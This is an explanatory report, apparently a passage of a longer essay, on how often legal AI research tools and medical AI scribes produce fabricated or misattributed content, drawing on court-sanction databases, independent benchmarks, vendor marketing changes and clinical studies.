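Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025. With a few exceptions, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Langham (2026) sorted the database's American entries as of 27 July 2026 in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland bar.

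| US cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded cases | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| Lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| Cases with a fine | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Referrals to disciplinary authorities | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Fewer than one in five recorded cases from 2025 led to a fine. Judges often only warn self-represented litigants, so the rate for lawyers is probably higher. But even if lawyers had received every fine in 2025, more than half of their cases would have ended without one. The figure for 2026 is lower, but many of those cases were still pending, so it doesn't show that judges have become more lenient. Affable's lawyer, for example, filed the first faulty brief more than seven months before the default judgment.

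The fines are usually small. Of the 97 in 2025, 37 fell between $1,000 and $5,000 and only four exceeded $50,000. Recorded monetary sanctions in the United States total more than $1.15 million, according to a LawDistrict analysis summarised by Legal Reader (2026). That averages about $1,000 per case across the roughly 1,100 American cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026, many of which brought no fine. The worked example in the previous section assumed that an error in a filing costs a lawyer $5,000, including lost fees and embarrassment. Even when a court notices the error, sanctions average only about a fifth of that, so most of the loss would have to come from clients and colleagues. Charlotin also told the news agency AFP that some lawyers with hallucinations in their briefs still win because they are right on the merits.

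LawDistrict also classified 3,609 errors in the recorded cases. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The last two add up to nearly half, and their real share is probably larger, because they are harder to spot than fabricated cases and the database includes only errors that someone found.

Self-represented litigants are also the larger group in Canada and Britain. Macintosh Zheng found 111 Canadian decisions up to March 2026 that flagged nonexistent cases, and 78% of them involved people without a lawyer. In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which includes suspected and disputed cases, 64% of entries involve self-represented litigants, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. These shares don't show which group makes more errors per filing, because nobody knows how many filings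 from each group relied on AI.

Most American lawyers caught submitting fabricated citations work alone or in small practices. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and public offices responsible, half were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. This is partly because such practices are common in American law. They are also less likely to have a junior colleague who can check citations before a brief is filed.

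### Has the problem peaked?

By late November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases worldwide. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The third-quarter count was 19% below the first. In February the Fifth Circuit had described the problem as "getting worse—not better".

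Delay in logging cases could explain the apparent collapse in the fourth quarter. Charlotin relies on searches and on tips from readers, so the most recent weeks are always incomplete. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, an older copy of the database shows roughly how incomplete. Its newest entry is dated 26 January 2026, and it had 979 decisions. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, and adding 26 days at the first quarter's average rate gives about 1,080 up to the same date, so the older copy was missing about 100. The fourth quarter's 117 cases, counted over its first 54 days, are also about 100 fewer than the third quarter's pace would have produced, so an ordinary backlog could account for the entire drop.

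Late additions don't explain the earlier decline as well, because the second quarter ended almost five months before the November count and most of those additions should have arrived by then. The third-quarter figure may still rise somewhat.

Fatigue among judges could reduce the count without any change in what people file. A case enters the database only if a judge discusses the matter more than in passing, and busy judges may prefer to ignore a bad citation and decide the dispute. According to Stanford CIS's notice of *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, judges have complained that fake citations distract from the merits of their cases. Judges who raise the issue don't always pursue it. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas issued a warning without determining whether the brief contained hallucinations, and Charlotin's own citation-checking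 software then found at least two. Charlotin also told Bloomberg Government that keeping up the database was "really starting to feel a bit too much". None of this shows that judges have become more likely to stay silent during 2026. Westlaw and Lexis keep separate counts, with 797 and 889 American cases in early June, but these also depend on what judges write. To find out, someone would have to run a citation checker on a random sample of filings from each quarter.

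If sanctions had made lawyers more careful, the number of cases involving them should have grown more slowly than the number involving self-represented litigants, who have less to fear from a fine and no licence to lose. In a rough comparison using Langham's figures, daily cases rose between 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 by a factor of about 2.2 for lawyers and about 2.3 for self-represented litigants. That very small difference is more likely to be noise than deterrence. The comparison stops in July, though, and figures for the autumn could look different.

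Individual cases also suggest that the threat of punishment has a limited effect, even on lawyers who must have known about the risk. A lawyer in Louisiana learned from a law clerk that a draft contained fabricated quotations, asked Claude to fix them, and filed the result without reading it. The lawyer was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course on AI. In Delaware, a lawyer who chaired a firm's AI subcommittee signed a brief full of quotations that an AI tool had made up.

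Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and research outside the law offers some support. UA.News reports in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* that researchers retested 50 widely reported model behaviours on newer systems and found that the latest ones almost never invent academic references. Legal citations may be a harder problem, especially for people using a free chatbot. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-4o was much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not continue. GPT-5.1, released by OpenAI in November 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than its best predecessors. If errors occurred independently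 at that rate, about three in four briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one error.

This result weakens Charlotin's explanation but doesn't refute it. The count began to fall in the spring of 2026, when people may have been using newer models than the ones tested. A tool can also improve while its model stays the same. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and web search and asked it to find errors they had planted in excerpts from real briefs. It caught every nonexistent case, 84% of misrepresented holdings and 83% of misquotations. A vendor that builds this kind of check into its product could remove nearly all fabricated citations before the lawyer sees them. A careful lawyer could also run the check separately, and the database can't be used to distinguish between these two possible causes of the decline.

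Better tools are the most plausible main cause of the decline, since the lawyers most exposed to sanctions had not improved more than everyone else by July. But the decline is modest and recent. Lee, a barrister who began counting British cases in February 2025 with two or three examples, expected technology to solve the problem by now and admits that this was wrong.

### Who pays for the error

Rule 11 applies to whoever signs or files a document, and an AI company does neither. In *Flycatcher* the client, Affable, lost the case and the lawyer had to pay for the investigation. To get its money back, Affable would presumably have to sue the lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). In *Farris* the lawyer lost the fee and the defendant had to wait for a new lawyer to start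 again. The Sixth Circuit cited research on the unreliability of legal AI tools, but it did so to warn lawyers that their duty to check covers products from trusted vendors too.

Thomson Reuters' *Hallucinations Report 2026* (2026), which draws on 17 interviews with judges and other specialists, likewise concludes that the integrity of the justice system rests with practitioners "and not in the tools they use". This position suits a company that sells such tools, but it also accurately describes how courts assign blame. In the Delaware case, the lawyer personally paid the $2,500 fine, and even the firm paid nothing. The judge noted that the firm had an AI policy, had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check AI output.

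A sanction can still hurt an AI company if lawyers read about it and stop buying the product. But they need to know which product was involved, and court records identified a tool in only 34 of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample. ChatGPT accounted for 18 of those, and Westlaw's and Lexis's AI products also appeared. The lawyers in the sample were also mostly small customers, and large firms rarely appear in these cases. An AI company loses far less revenue when a solo practitioner cancels a chatbot subscription after a $2,500 fine than when a large firm moves its business elsewhere.

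## How accurate are legal research tools when outsiders test them?

Court records rarely show which tool produced a bad citation, so they are little help to a lawyer choosing a research product. Testing several products on the same questions would be much more useful. It would also give vendors a reason to improve accuracy, because a good score could win them customers. Outsiders have run only a few such tests, and the largest vendors have stayed out of some of them.

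### How a research tool finds and uses cases

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes how retrieval-augmented generation works. The software first turns the lawyer's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the documents whose embeddings are most similar. The language model then writes its answer from those documents.

The search can fail because similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance. A rule from another state, or one that a later court overturned, may match the wording of a question perfectly. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* describes a test that asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real Virginia case decided by another judge, so checking only that the case existed would not have revealed the error. The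 case probably looked like a close match because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the text used the word "judge" nine times.

The model can also misread a document that the search correctly retrieved. Besides the court's own decision, a judgment usually sets out the losing side's arguments and the lower courts' rulings, and the model may mistake either for the decision. When a narrow exception conflicts with a general rule, the model may follow the rule even if the retrieved document states the exception, because its training text contained far more about the rule.

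In answering one trial question, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which came from a case the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case, which was still valid but described the old test, so software that flags overruled cases would not have flagged the citation.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale ran the first systematic test of these products in the spring of 2024. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool searched cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles about legal practice by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without any database. Dahl and colleagues had earlier found that general models hallucinated on 58% to 82%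 of legal queries, but nobody had measured how much a legal database helped.

The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned points on which courts disagree or the law has changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers preregistered the study by depositing the questions with an outside body before running the test, so they could not later drop questions that the tools had answered too well.

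The researchers scored each answer by hand. They counted an answer as correct if it was factually right and relevant, and as incorrect if it contained any false information. They also checked whether correct answers were grounded, meaning that the cited sources supported the main claims. For example, a tool might state that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. The statement is correct, but the study would call it "misgrounded" because the case doesn't support it. The researchers classed an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or cited nothing for its main claims. Another scorer marked a sample of 48 answers without seeing the first scores, and agreed with those scores 85% of the time.

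| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 | almost half |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools. Ask Practical Law AI did well on hallucinations mainly because it often gave no usable answer. When it and the Westlaw tool did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The comparison also disadvantaged GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages abstention. This makes the weak results of these two Thomson Reuters products more striking, especially since the Westlaw tool appears to have run on GPT-4 itself.

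Many of the errors were hard to spot. For example, the Westlaw tool stated that giving a lender the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as returning part of the loan money. It cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. The case was real and on the right subject, so a lawyer would have had to read it to discover the mistake. The tool also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

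In the worked example about checking citations, reading a judgment was worthwhile if more than 1 citation in 40 was misattributed, or 1 in 20 if only half of missed errors ever surfaced. If each answer cites six cases and every hallucination is a misattribution, Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate means about 1 citation in 33 is wrong, and Westlaw's 33% means about 1 in 15. A Westlaw customer therefore had good reason to read every judgment. For a Lexis customer it was a close call, so the better tool was already near the point at which customers stop checking.

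The researchers chose questions that would expose the weaknesses of retrieval, so lawyers probably saw fewer errors in routine work. The test also graded each answer as a whole. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw had more chances to make a mistake and its customers had more to check.

### Objections from the vendors

Thomson Reuters refused the Stanford researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, and granted it only after they had published results without it. When the Westlaw results came out, the company replied that its own tests had found a lower error rate. Guha, Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the Stanford study, put the company's figure at 10% in *There is no free benchmark* (2026) and note that it had never released one before. They accept that a different choice of questions could explain the gap between the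 company's 10% and Stanford's 33%, but nobody can tell, because only the Stanford team published its questions.

Even 10% was far more than the company had advertised. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". The executive seems to have meant only invented cases, statutes and regulations, which would make the claim more plausible. LexisNexis also used "hallucination" narrowly. It promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and later explained that this was not a promise of perfection. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by that definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still be hallucination-free.

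The vendors' best objection is that the results quickly went out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis launched in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. The study's percentages therefore don't measure the error rates of legal AI today. The study does show that in 2024 two companies with very demanding customers were selling tools that made frequent mistakes while describing them as if they did not.

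### A near-tie with ChatGPT

In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a test of four legal tools on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Law firms supplied more than 500 samples of work with reference answers. For comparison, a staffing company had ordinary lawyers do the same work without telling them it was a test. Vals scored the results with a language model that checked each answer against a list of required points.

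The tools did best when they were given the relevant document. On questions about documents, Harvey Assistant, made by the start-up Harvey, scored 94.8%, CoCounsel 89.6% and the lawyers 70.1%. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts, with 79.7% against 65.0% for the best tool, and at research in American company filings. But Vals had left legal research for a separate study, so these results don't show whether the errors that the Stanford team found had become rarer.

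Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research followed in October 2025. Six law firms helped write 200 questions typical of private practice. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered them in July, as did ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

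| | Specialist tools (average) | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Quality of sources | 76% | 70% | lower than every AI product |

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests that the lawyers would have done much better with stronger incentives and a supervising partner to send weak answers back. They also lost marks for giving brief answers. They had fewer zero scores than the AI products, and sometimes understood a question that the products misinterpreted. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers realised that it concerned securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question.

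The accuracy figures can't be compared directly with those from the Stanford study. Vals gave two points out of three to an answer that reached the right conclusion with minor errors, whereas Magesh and colleagues would have classed it as a hallucination. ChatGPT could also now search the web, unlike the unaided model of 2024.

The near-tie is a problem for the argument about professional customers. If lawyers' spending were what made AI accurate, the products that depend on it should have given right answers more often than the general product, which OpenAI does not sell mainly to lawyers. They did better only on sources, though that may still be worth paying for because a good citation makes an answer easier to check. Rayan Krishnan of Vals told Artificial Lawyer that the underlying models had improved very quickly at using information from the web and avoiding hallucinations. That improvement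 also benefits specialist vendors, since many of them build on the same models.

The products most lawyers use were missing from the comparison. According to Legal Tech Monitor, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. The third large research company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

### Tests from 2026

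*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two market leaders on fifty-state surveys, a task that both advertise heavily. These surveys establish which American states have a certain kind of law. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables that government lawyers had spent months compiling. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. An ordinary retrieval system had scored about 70% in an earlier study, and answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

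Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the tables, but half of its yes answers were wrong. For example, it said Alaska may recover food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but it cited provisions on other subjects. Lexis+ AI gave fewer wrong yes answers but found only 29% of the laws.

A customer is much more likely to discover Westlaw's kind of mistake. When a tool wrongly includes a state, it cites a statute that the lawyer can read, but the lawyer can find an omitted state only by repeating the research. If customers' checking shapes these products, vendors have more reason to remove wrong inclusions than omissions. The Lexis+ AI results fit that pattern, although Westlaw's do not.

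The government's tables contained errors. The researchers also tested their own system, STARA, and found that 135 of its 181 apparent false alarms were real laws the government lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The commercial tools' scores remain uncorrected, but the correction would probably not raise them much. Only five of 47 sampled apparent false alarms from Westlaw were real laws, which would add about four percentage points overall. Lexis+ AI might even lose points, because it would have missed many of the newly found laws too.

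The test covered one area of law, its designers had a competing system, and Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question forced them to leave out context. Still, STARA's results show that better accuracy was technically possible. STARA took about 50 minutes to survey all the states on one question, while the vendors advertise surveys "in minutes". On a set of 24 answers, Lexis+ AI's accuracy also rose from 66% to 83% when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of fifty. Customers can more easily see how fast a survey is than how many states it has left out.

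General models continue to improve. In August 2026, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* tested them on research problems written by practising lawyers, with tools for searching case law and the web. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 91% of the available marks but met every requirement on only 55% of the problems. Vals treats the stricter figure as the main result because a nearly right answer can mislead a lawyer more than a plainly wrong one. Every model did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities. Vals tested models, not legal products, so the results don't show how accurate the research tools from Westlaw or Lexis are.

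Thomson Reuters has built its own test, CoCoBench. More than 100 legal specialists contributed to it, according to *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (2026) by Tyler Alexander, who is in charge of CoCounsel's reliability. Alexander published the first results that August in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026). CoCounsel completed 50 tasks in less than eight minutes each, compared with the roughly six hours each would have taken a lawyer. Experienced lawyers judged its work better than an expert's model answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. This is impressive if true, but the company chose the tasks, and the figure doesn't show how bad the work was on the rest.

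CoCoBench also sorts what can go wrong with a legal claim:

- the claim has no citation;
- the reasoning behind it is incorrect;
- the authority it cites is fabricated;
- the claim is attributed to the wrong source.

The last category has degrees, so a passage that partly supports a claim counts as a lesser fault than one that doesn't support it at all. Alexander writes that misattribution can be more dangerous than fabrication, a point Magesh and colleagues had made against Thomson Reuters's marketing two years earlier. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes also checking whether the source has authority in the relevant court and on the relevant date. Thomson Reuters now measures the right thing, but Alexander gives no error rate for any of the categories, so customers can't use them to compare products.

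In Singapore, the AI testing company Resaro tested LawNet AI, the Singapore Academy of Law's research assistant, for wrong or incomplete answers and for answers that changed when a question was reworded. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes the method and the lessons learned but gives no scores, which leaves customers with a similar information gap.

### What the tests changed

An audit of this kind might lead a vendor to improve its product, advertise it more carefully, or avoid the next audit. The evidence is clearest for advertising. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin compares vendors' current web pages with archived copies. In the spring of 2024, LexisNexis published a post on how Lexis+ AI "Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". It has since changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title and removed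 the opening paragraph, which repeated the original claim. The old wording remains in the web address and in the version for Australian customers.

Other vendors made similar changes. Casetext, which first developed CoCounsel, had said that the product "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters bought Casetext and later promised only fewer hallucinations and told users to verify everything. vLex advertised "safeguarding against hallucination" until mid-2024, then switched to the slogan "trust but verify".

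Some vendors were careful from the start, though Charlotin had expected to find that they first promised perfection and then retreated. Thomson Reuters advised lawyers to check sources even while claiming to avoid hallucinations, and Harvey published its own hallucination rate in 2024. Exaggeration also continued after the Stanford study appeared. The start-up UnlikelyAI was still advertising "hallucination-free" AI a year later, in mid-2025, and dropped the phrase only later.

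The timing suggests the study contributed to the retreat, but vendors had other reasons to be careful by then. Courts were catching more lawyers with false citations, and one was fined $3,500 despite quoting LexisNexis's promise in defence. Charlotin's method also can't capture what sales staff tell customers. Another lawyer blamed training sessions where the vendor Eve had described its safeguards, although Eve's website already used the slogan "trust but verify".

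More careful advertising helps if it persuades lawyers to check, but it can mainly shift responsibility for errors to the customer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, long after the company began telling users to verify its output.

Some vendors also use test results in their advertising. Thomson Reuters promotes CoCounsel with the February 2025 Vals results, where it did well. Guha and colleagues describe a more misleading example, in which Paxton AI, a smaller vendor, announced a score above 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The test asked whether one case had explicitly overruled another, a question that simple word-counting programs can answer almost perfectly.

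Avoidance is harder to prove, because a company need not explain why it stays out of a study. LexisNexis may be an example. It entered the first Vals study but withdrew from the three document tasks after Vals had written the report. Its only remaining task was legal research, which Vals then moved to the second study, and LexisNexis did not appear in that study either. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that readers would take the first withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as an admission of poor results. Vals lets every vendor withdraw before publication, which makes vendors easier to recruit but probably makes the published scores look better than the industry's actual performance.

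Legal research vendors still withdraw from tests, though in theory this shouldn't work for long. If buyers treat a missing score as a bad sign, every vendor with an above-average score gains by publishing it. Buyers then think even less of the vendors that haven't published, so the better ones among them have to publish too, until only the weakest hold out. Artificial Lawyer argues that the big brands have more to lose from a comparison, even if they fall short by only one point. Withdrawing makes sense for a company only if its customers will stay when it refuses to be tested.

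It is unclear whether the audits improved the products. Nobody has published a repeat of the Stanford questions on the current versions of the same tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that independent evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. Charlotin is certain the tools have improved a great deal, and calls people who still cite the Stanford study against vendors "foolish and cringe". Much of that improvement probably came from better models, which the vendors would have adopted anyway. CoCoBench is the best sign that criticism influenced development, since it measures the fault that was missing from Thomson Reuters' earlier claims.

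Legal research tools still misattribute claims to real cases. The CoCounsel brief in *Farris* cited only real cases but misdescribed one of them. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender reports that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. Automatic checking is only a partial remedy. GPT-5 caught most of the errors researchers planted in legal briefs, but roughly six in ten of its warnings were false, judging by its scores in Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). A lawyer would have to investigate every warning, so the check saves less work than its catch rate suggests.

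Large law firms can afford to test several products side by side, but Guha and colleagues point out that a firm that finds the best tool gains an advantage over its rivals and has little reason to share its results. Small firms can't afford such trials, and academics often can't get access to the products or earn much credit for repeating an old test. In Klein and Leffler's model, reputation works best when buyers share what they find, but the buyers best able to judge legal AI have a commercial reason not to share.

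## Does the argument hold in medicine and finance, where errors surface late?

When a lawyer files a fabricated citation, the opposing side has a strong reason to check it, but nobody has the same incentive to check a doctor's work. If an AI tool writes the wrong drug into a patient's record, the next person to rely on the entry may be another doctor a year later, who has no particular reason to doubt it. An investor who trusts a tool's mistaken analysis of a company may eventually lose money, but this can take years, and bad luck would explain the loss equally well.

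In Klein and Leffler's model, sellers have less incentive to be careful when errors surface late. Medicine and finance are therefore harder tests of the argument than law, even though both have expert users, large budgets and plenty of regulation. Their main uses of AI also differ in who could push for accuracy.

| Use of AI | Who pays | Who checks | When an error shows | Who bears most of the loss |
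|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes of medical visits | Hospitals and clinics | The doctor who signs the note | The same day, at a later visit, or never | The patient |
| Answering doctors' clinical questions | Advertisers, in the case of OpenEvidence | The doctor who asked | When treatment fails, if anyone makes the connection | The patient |
| Extracting figures from company accounts | Banks and investment firms | The analyst | As soon as someone opens the accounts | The firm |
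| Judging a company's prospects | Banks and investment firms | Senior colleagues, and later the market | After months or years | The firm or its clients |

### AI scribes and their errors

An AI scribe drafts the record of a medical visit. A phone or computer records the conversation, speech recognition turns it into text, and a language model arranges the text into a note with the patient's history, the findings and the plan. The doctor corrects the draft, signs it and is then responsible for its contents.

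The doctor was in the room, so checking the scribe's draft should be easy, and some errors are obvious. In a Dutch-language example from *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a report that the patient was having no fun. A wrong dose or an omission is harder to spot because nothing in the text looks wrong.

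In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis graded AI drafts of their own notes in the summer of 2024. They graded 356 of the 7,545 notes the AI scribe drafted, usually on the day of the visit.

| Error | Notes with the error | Notes where it could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
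| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

An accidental inclusion is something from the conversation that doesn't belong in the note or that the scribe attached to the wrong person. The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and a made-up instruction from the doctor to take aspirin for ankle pain. In all, 5.3% of the notes had at least one error that could do serious harm if uncorrected, and about two thirds had no problems.

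If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error, and the doctors' editing was the main protection against these errors. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply individual figures, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. If unchanged notes were as likely as the rest to contain a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 drafts went into the record with a serious error uncorrected. The true number may be lower, because a doctor who sees a serious error will edit the note. It may also be higher, because the doctors could report only the errors they had noticed, and they reported them from memory, typically about four hours later.

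Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, so an AI scribe's error rate means little without a human comparison. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes such a comparison by researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration, who gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher for every visit. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

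Some of the recordings were difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. These conditions are common in real clinics. But the human writers were working from a recording for a study, and a doctor writing up a long day's visits in the evening would probably do worse.

### What hospitals measure when they buy

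Three randomised trials of AI scribes had reported results by 2026, all concerning doctors' time or well-being. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual methods for two months. Time spent writing notes, the main outcome, fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group, while the 1.7% fall with DAX was too small to distinguish from chance. Burnout and workload scores suggested an improvement with both tools.

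The UCLA researchers measured accuracy only by asking the doctors. On a five-point scale, the doctors put the frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies at 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common errors, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The trial recorded one mild adverse event, but it lasted only two months, and an error in a medical record can take longer than that to cause harm.

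Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, tested the scribe Abridge with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The researchers randomly assigned participants to start using the scribe in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfilment. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that exhaustion and disengagement fell, but the gain in fulfilment was not statistically significant. The scribe also saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day. The third trial, which *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* mentions, let participants try two scribes in turn and also found less burnout and less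 time spent on notes.

The Wisconsin team had a language model grade almost 8,000 of the notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. Professional coders also checked whether the billed diagnoses matched the documentation in a sample of about 6,100 notes. The AI notes scored 6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 for the human ones. Documentation of the billed diagnoses determines payment, so it is the part of a note that someone outside the clinic is most likely to check. The result fits the theory that AI is more accurate where people check its work, although a single comparison can't show that checking caused the higher score.

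Hospitals have good reasons to keep an AI scribe whose error rate they don't know. By early 2026 the Wisconsin system had cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. Nearly all of the ten participants interviewed said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the software. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor can change the tool without notice, so it may work differently in week 15 than in week 2. The health system therefore checks every two weeks for sudden shifts in how clinicians use the tool and how long they spend on notes. These checks might reveal a bad update if doctors had to make many more corrections, but probably not if the tool merely left more out of the notes.

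Scribes also bring in money. A University of California, San Francisco study of 1,565 doctors found 5.8% more billable work among those who adopted a scribe, with no increase in rejected claims. Advisory Board (2026) puts the gain at roughly $3,000 a year per doctor. Part of it may come from seeing more patients and part from fuller notes, which can justify a higher billing code for the same visit. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* quotes the view that doctors previously billed for less work than they did. If so, the new bills are more accurate.

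Insurers pay for the higher codes, so they have the strongest financial reason to question the notes. Digital Health Insights reports that nearly 70% of actuaries in a PwC survey listed AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost drivers. But an insurer that disputes a bill normally compares it with the note, which the AI drafted. This check rewards notes that are detailed and consistent with the bill, and it can't reveal a symptom that the patient mentioned and the scribe left out. An insurer can also cut what it pays for every visit without finding out which notes are wrong.

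A large buyer can give accuracy very little weight. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 AI scribe vendors from which doctors and clinics could buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the agency scored bidders out of 530 points, with up to 159 for a presence in Ontario and up to 20 for the accuracy of the notes. Vendors needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for accuracy, so one could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved. The successful vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

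The agency had tested the tools on two simulated conversations, and medical professionals had reviewed the notes:

- 9 of the 20 approved scribes made things up, such as a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned;
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

The vendors had produced these notes on their own premises and submitted them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and sent in the best one, so the tests may even have made the scribes look better than they were.

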